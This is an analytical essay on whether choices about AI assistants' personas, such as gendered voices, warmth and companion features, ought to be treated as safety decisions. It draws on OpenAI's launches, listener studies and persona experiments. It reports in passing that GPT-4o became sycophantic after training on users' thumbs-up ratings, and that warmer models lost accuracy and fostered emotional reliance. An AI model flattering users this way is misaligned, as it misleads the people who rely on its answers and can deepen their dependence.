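Feminist critics have a different objection, which would remain even if every user chose carefully. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, describe an AI facilitator for live events with a male voice. A faculty member asked whether the team could offer a female voice. Brennan and Cheong worried that if two agents behaved identically, users could choose between them only by gender, and the menu would become "a referendum on gender". They proposed giving the second agent its own personality, but saw a risk that a warmer, more deferential female character would act out the stereotype.

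Offering equal numbers of male and female voices doesn't solve this. ElevenLabs has two of each in every one of its flirtatious categories. In the listening test described earlier, *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* found that people still chose more dominant adjectives for the male voices and more submissive ones for the female voices.

Offering a menu of voices helps users who dislike the voice a company picked. It does less to address the worry about dependence, because a lonely person may well choose the voice that is worst for them. It doesn't address the equality objection at all if users freely choose the stereotypical voice.

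### Does anyone have to intend the harm?

Until the sycophancy episode, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with "direct harms performed by a malicious user". But GPT-4o could become sycophantic without any malicious user, because OpenAI trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) states that humanlike behavior can emerge even when no designer intended it. It defines harm as a condition in which sustained interaction undermines a user's well-being or emotional autonomy. This definition doesn't depend on intent, and neither does the equality argument, because a speech generator can give every nurse a female voice without anyone asking for it.

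FIRE's legal argument supports the opposite view. FIRE notes that American courts have traditionally not made speakers pay for psychological harm to people who chose to listen, even when that harm was foreseeable. This is a serious argument about who should pay damages, but a much weaker one against testing, because a company can want to know whether its voice makes people dependent even if it has done nothing wrong.

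### Can developers judge one trait at a time?

When OpenAI made ChatGPT friendlier in November 2025, a spokesperson told Axios that people often conflate warmth with sycophancy. The spokesperson said OpenAI can "train and test these behaviors independently", so a model can become friendlier without becoming more agreeable or less accurate. If that is right, developers could treat warmth as a matter of taste while safety staff watch for sycophancy.

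Personality and safety may not be fully separate. Training for warmth can make a model less accurate. The friendlier model that the spokesperson was defending also did slightly worse on emotional reliance, a risk the statement didn't mention. The sycophantic update combined changes that had each looked good separately.

*Situating Vulnerability* describes a similar problem from the user's side. A system may remember earlier conversations, speak warmly and maintain a sense of continuity. None of these features is deceptive by itself, but together they encourage people to see the exchange as a relationship. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people become attached even to systems that lack a humanlike voice or appearance, and that calling a product an "AI companion" may be enough to encourage attachment. Changing the voice may therefore reduce attachment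 less than a company hopes.

Thred's *Why are all AI assistants feminised* quotes Strengers as saying that assistants are gendered by "the types of things they say, their personalities, their form, and their purpose" as well as by voice.

Brennan and Cheong have some direct evidence on how much a persona affects a model's answers. They built 17 characters on the same model and asked them the same questions. Every character got the factual questions right, which fits Simo's assurance that ChatGPT's preset styles don't change its capabilities. But the characters differed in what else they mentioned. Asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the one written as an advanced physics student added that the answer differs in the arithmetic computers normally use.

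The differences also affected practical advice. Asked about a coworker who kept taking credit for the user's work, a skeptical character and an earnest one both recommended a calm conversation, but only the skeptical one advised gathering evidence before going to a manager. Someone who picked the earnest character for its pleasant manner would have missed that useful advice. This comparison covered only two characters and two advice questions, so it can't show how common such gaps are, but it is a good reason to test what each persona recommends before describing the difference as style.

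### What would the safety label change?

Whether a company classifies these choices as safety decisions affects what it measures. Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI had people compare it with the older voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes and say which they preferred. This is a sensible product test, but it can't show who will be calling the assistant every night three months later. OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance and has promised to monitor it over the longer term after launch, so it already treats some effects of a persona as safety matters.

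OpenAI does not seem to treat the gender of a voice as a safety decision, since its system card for GPT-Live mentions no test of it. A broader definition of safety might not change this. The measured effects of a voice's gender on trust are small and inconsistent, so a safety team that ranked risks by harm to users would probably put gender near the bottom. Vijeyarasa instead wants laws that classify gendered harm as high-risk, require gender impact assessments and make companies show that they have minimized the harm. Canada requires such assessments for government systems but not for private companies. If the equality critics are right about who gets hurt, a separate assessment makes more sense than adding gender to a safety test.

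The power to block a launch probably matters more than any test. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed its planned erotic mode. The company's age checks also misidentified about 12 percent of minors as adults, which could have let through 12 million of its 100 million weekly underage users. Yet The Next Web suggests that the decisive objection may have come from investors, who saw a "relatively small upside" in the feature. OpenAI's decision was cautious, but a more profitable feature with the same error rate might have been launched. A maximum error rate set in advance would not have depended on the size of the market.

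Treating these choices as safety decisions could also lead companies to disclose more. OpenAI publishes safety results in system cards, whereas Amazon gave no figures for the listener tests behind Alexa's voice. Companies could publish listener research without calling it safety work, but few have.

### What would it cost?

The most obvious drawback is a duller assistant. In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no such problems (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again*, 2025). The petitioners complained that their conversations felt hollow. These losses add up across users, as harms do. If a cautious voice slightly annoyed one in ten of the 150 million users, 15 million people would be worse off.

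Caution can also be paternalistic. Removing the warmer persona altogether overrides adults who understand the risk and want that persona anyway, while a calmer default still lets them turn the warmth up. FIRE's objections apply mainly to courts and legislatures, so they are compatible with a company deciding that its own product needs more testing.

A reader who commented on Simo's post argued that if careful companies won't offer companionship, less scrupulous ones will. This is plausible, given how differently OpenAI and xAI have handled sexual content, but it can't justify every risky feature, because any company could make the same argument about its rivals.

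Delay is also a drawback, especially for a small developer that can't afford large trials. Such a developer could start by reviewing the personas that most plausibly cause serious harm, such as a flirtatious or intensely affectionate default, and let users pick an accent without a safety review.

Fixing a persona after launch can itself hurt users. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when the companion's personality was updated. A company that releases an affectionate persona before investigating its effects may be unable to withdraw it later without hurting the people it was worried about.
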